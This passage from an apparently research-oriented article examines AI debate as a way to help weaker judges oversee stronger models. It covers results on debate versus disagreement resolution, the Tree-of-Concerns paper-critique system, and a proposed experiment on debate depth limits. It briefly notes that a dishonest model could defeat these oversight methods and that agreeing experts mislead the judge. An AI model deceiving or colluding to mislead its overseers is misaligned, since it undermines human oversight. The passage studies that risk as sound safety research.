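| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Two separate five-turn arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
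| Five-turn debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| More accurate expert | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

After five turns of debate, the judges did no better than if they had guessed between the experts' two answers, which would be right half the time. They did better when each expert argued separately for the same number of turns, so the experts' replies to each other seem to have made the right answer harder to recognize.

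In an example from the study, the debaters have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. One debater gives the solution in the first round: (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. The other says that 3 + 3 = 6 is the crucial step, but never produces a solution that uses it. The two repeat these positions for five rounds. The judge makes the right choice, but could have checked the equation after the first round.

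Disagreement resolution did better overall, but its early stopping rule may not be the reason, because the experts in this method also had a different goal and could change their minds. Jiang and colleagues capped debates at five turns throughout, so they didn't test whether a cap of two or ten would have worked better. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking often agreed within two turns.

When the experts agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so a wrong shared answer nearly always led to a wrong verdict. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often agreed on the wrong answer. Accuracy there was about 38 percent, compared with about 57 percent when they argued separately.

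Only 12 discussions reached the cap with the experts still disagreeing. The judge then had to choose the stronger reasoning or reject both answers, and was told to prefer arguments from basic principles to unsupported claims. The rule is clear, but 12 cases are too few to show how well it works. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They expect both methods to be vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

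Longer exchanges may help stronger judges more than weaker ones. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can get useful information from the conflict.

### Adding a level

*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) varies depth as well as the number of arguments. The system looks for weaknesses that authors didn't acknowledge in their scientific papers. Five critics, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each focus on one area: scope, methods, theory, reproducibility or fairness.

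Each concern goes through a short debate. A critic states it with a quotation from the paper, an advocate for the paper's authors replies, and the critic revises or withdraws it. A moderator then decides whether to add a more specific concern one level below. It does so if at least two of these conditions hold:

- The concern points to a deeper problem.
- The evidence supports a more specific claim.
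- The new claim would add information instead of rephrasing the old one.

For example, one critic objected that a paper about generating audio claimed "broad applicability" but had tested only singing and instruments playing one note at a time. The system split this objection into two narrower ones. The first was that the method couldn't handle drums or several notes at once, and the second was that the claim of "high-fidelity generation" relied on the same limited tests.

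The researchers tested the system on 100 papers. They compared its findings with weaknesses that peer reviewers or later papers had identified, and used a language model to decide which matched. Coverage is the share of known weaknesses that appear among the system's top ten findings. Precision is the share of its findings that match a known weakness. In some versions, a final panel could correct or reject findings.

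| Maximum depth | Panel review | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 14.9% | 21.4% |
| 1 | No | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| 1 | Yes | 36.1% | 40.3% |
| 2 | Yes | 37.4% | 22.1% |

The first extra level helped a lot, partly because it produced more findings. At depth 0, coverage was the same for the top five findings as for the top ten, which suggests that the system rarely had more than one finding per critic. Coverage for the top five alone still rose from 14.9 to 26.0 percent, so the more specific concerns were also useful.

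The second extra level increased coverage by only 1.3 percentage points and reduced precision by 18.2. The average number of added branches per paper rose from 5.2 to 14.8. According to the researchers, the system was splitting already specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones. They therefore set the depth limit at 1.

The deeper concerns may still have been valid despite the loss of precision, because each known weakness could match only one finding and overlapping concerns counted as misses. The researchers also examined 100 unmatched findings from the depth-1 version. They judged that 40 were real weaknesses described too specifically to match, 27 were plausible weaknesses that nobody had recorded, 20 were already acknowledged in the papers, and only 13 were wrong.

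Finding weaknesses is also a different task from judging a disputed answer. Each new concern in Tree-of-Concerns is a separate finding, unlike a subclaim in a recursive debate, so the first concern can be right even if the ones below it are wrong. Stopping at depth 1 leaves no dispute for a judge to settle. The results show that further division can produce repetitive claims, but not that a recursive debate should stop after one level.

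Experiments with prover-estimator debate are more relevant to depth limits because that format is recursive. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test the format on long texts with checkable answers, and studied how its incentives could go wrong even when the rewards carefully followed the theory. Comparing several depth limits in such an experiment would provide more relevant evidence than counting weaknesses in papers.

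### Testing what happens at the limit

None of these studies ends a recursive debate at several chosen depths and compares different verdict rules. Some of their tasks may also not need much depth. If one critique gives a judge most of the benefit of debate, the judge can probably check the disputed point without further subclaims. The questions in Jiang and colleagues' experiment were much harder for the judges, but the debaters could not narrow the dispute level by level.

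A direct test could use computer programs with known results. Suppose a program runs for 1,024 steps and the judge can check eight of them. Under the halving protocol, a depth limit of three would leave 128 steps in dispute, a limit of five would leave 32, and a limit of seven would leave the eight that the judge can check.

At each limit, researchers could compare four verdict rules: the judge chooses a winner, the claimant wins by default, the claimant loses by default, or the debate is a draw. The debaters should know the limit and the rule before they start. Applying all four rules to the same finished debates would require fewer debates, but it would not show whether the rules change how the debaters behave.

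The first debater should also be able to choose its answer, or to give none and score zero. The researchers could then measure how often each rule leads it to give a true answer, a false answer or no answer. Adding shorter programs would show whether a strict burden of proof makes the debater avoid only the questions that need a deep argument. Training the models would be the best test, but the researchers could start by selecting the models' most successful answers, as Arcadia Alignment did, which would take less compute.

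Each combination of limit and rule would need about 200 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 90 percent correct answers. Three limits and four rules make 12 combinations, so the experiment would need about 2,400 debates. At the limit of seven, the judge can check the final claim, so the verdict rule should make little difference. If it makes a larger difference, something other than truncation is affecting the results.

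For arguments in ordinary language, researchers could let debates about physics puzzles continue until a judge can check the final claim. They could then show other judges the same debates with the last few levels removed and see how the verdicts change. They would also have to repeat some debates under the shorter limit, in case it changes how the debaters argue.
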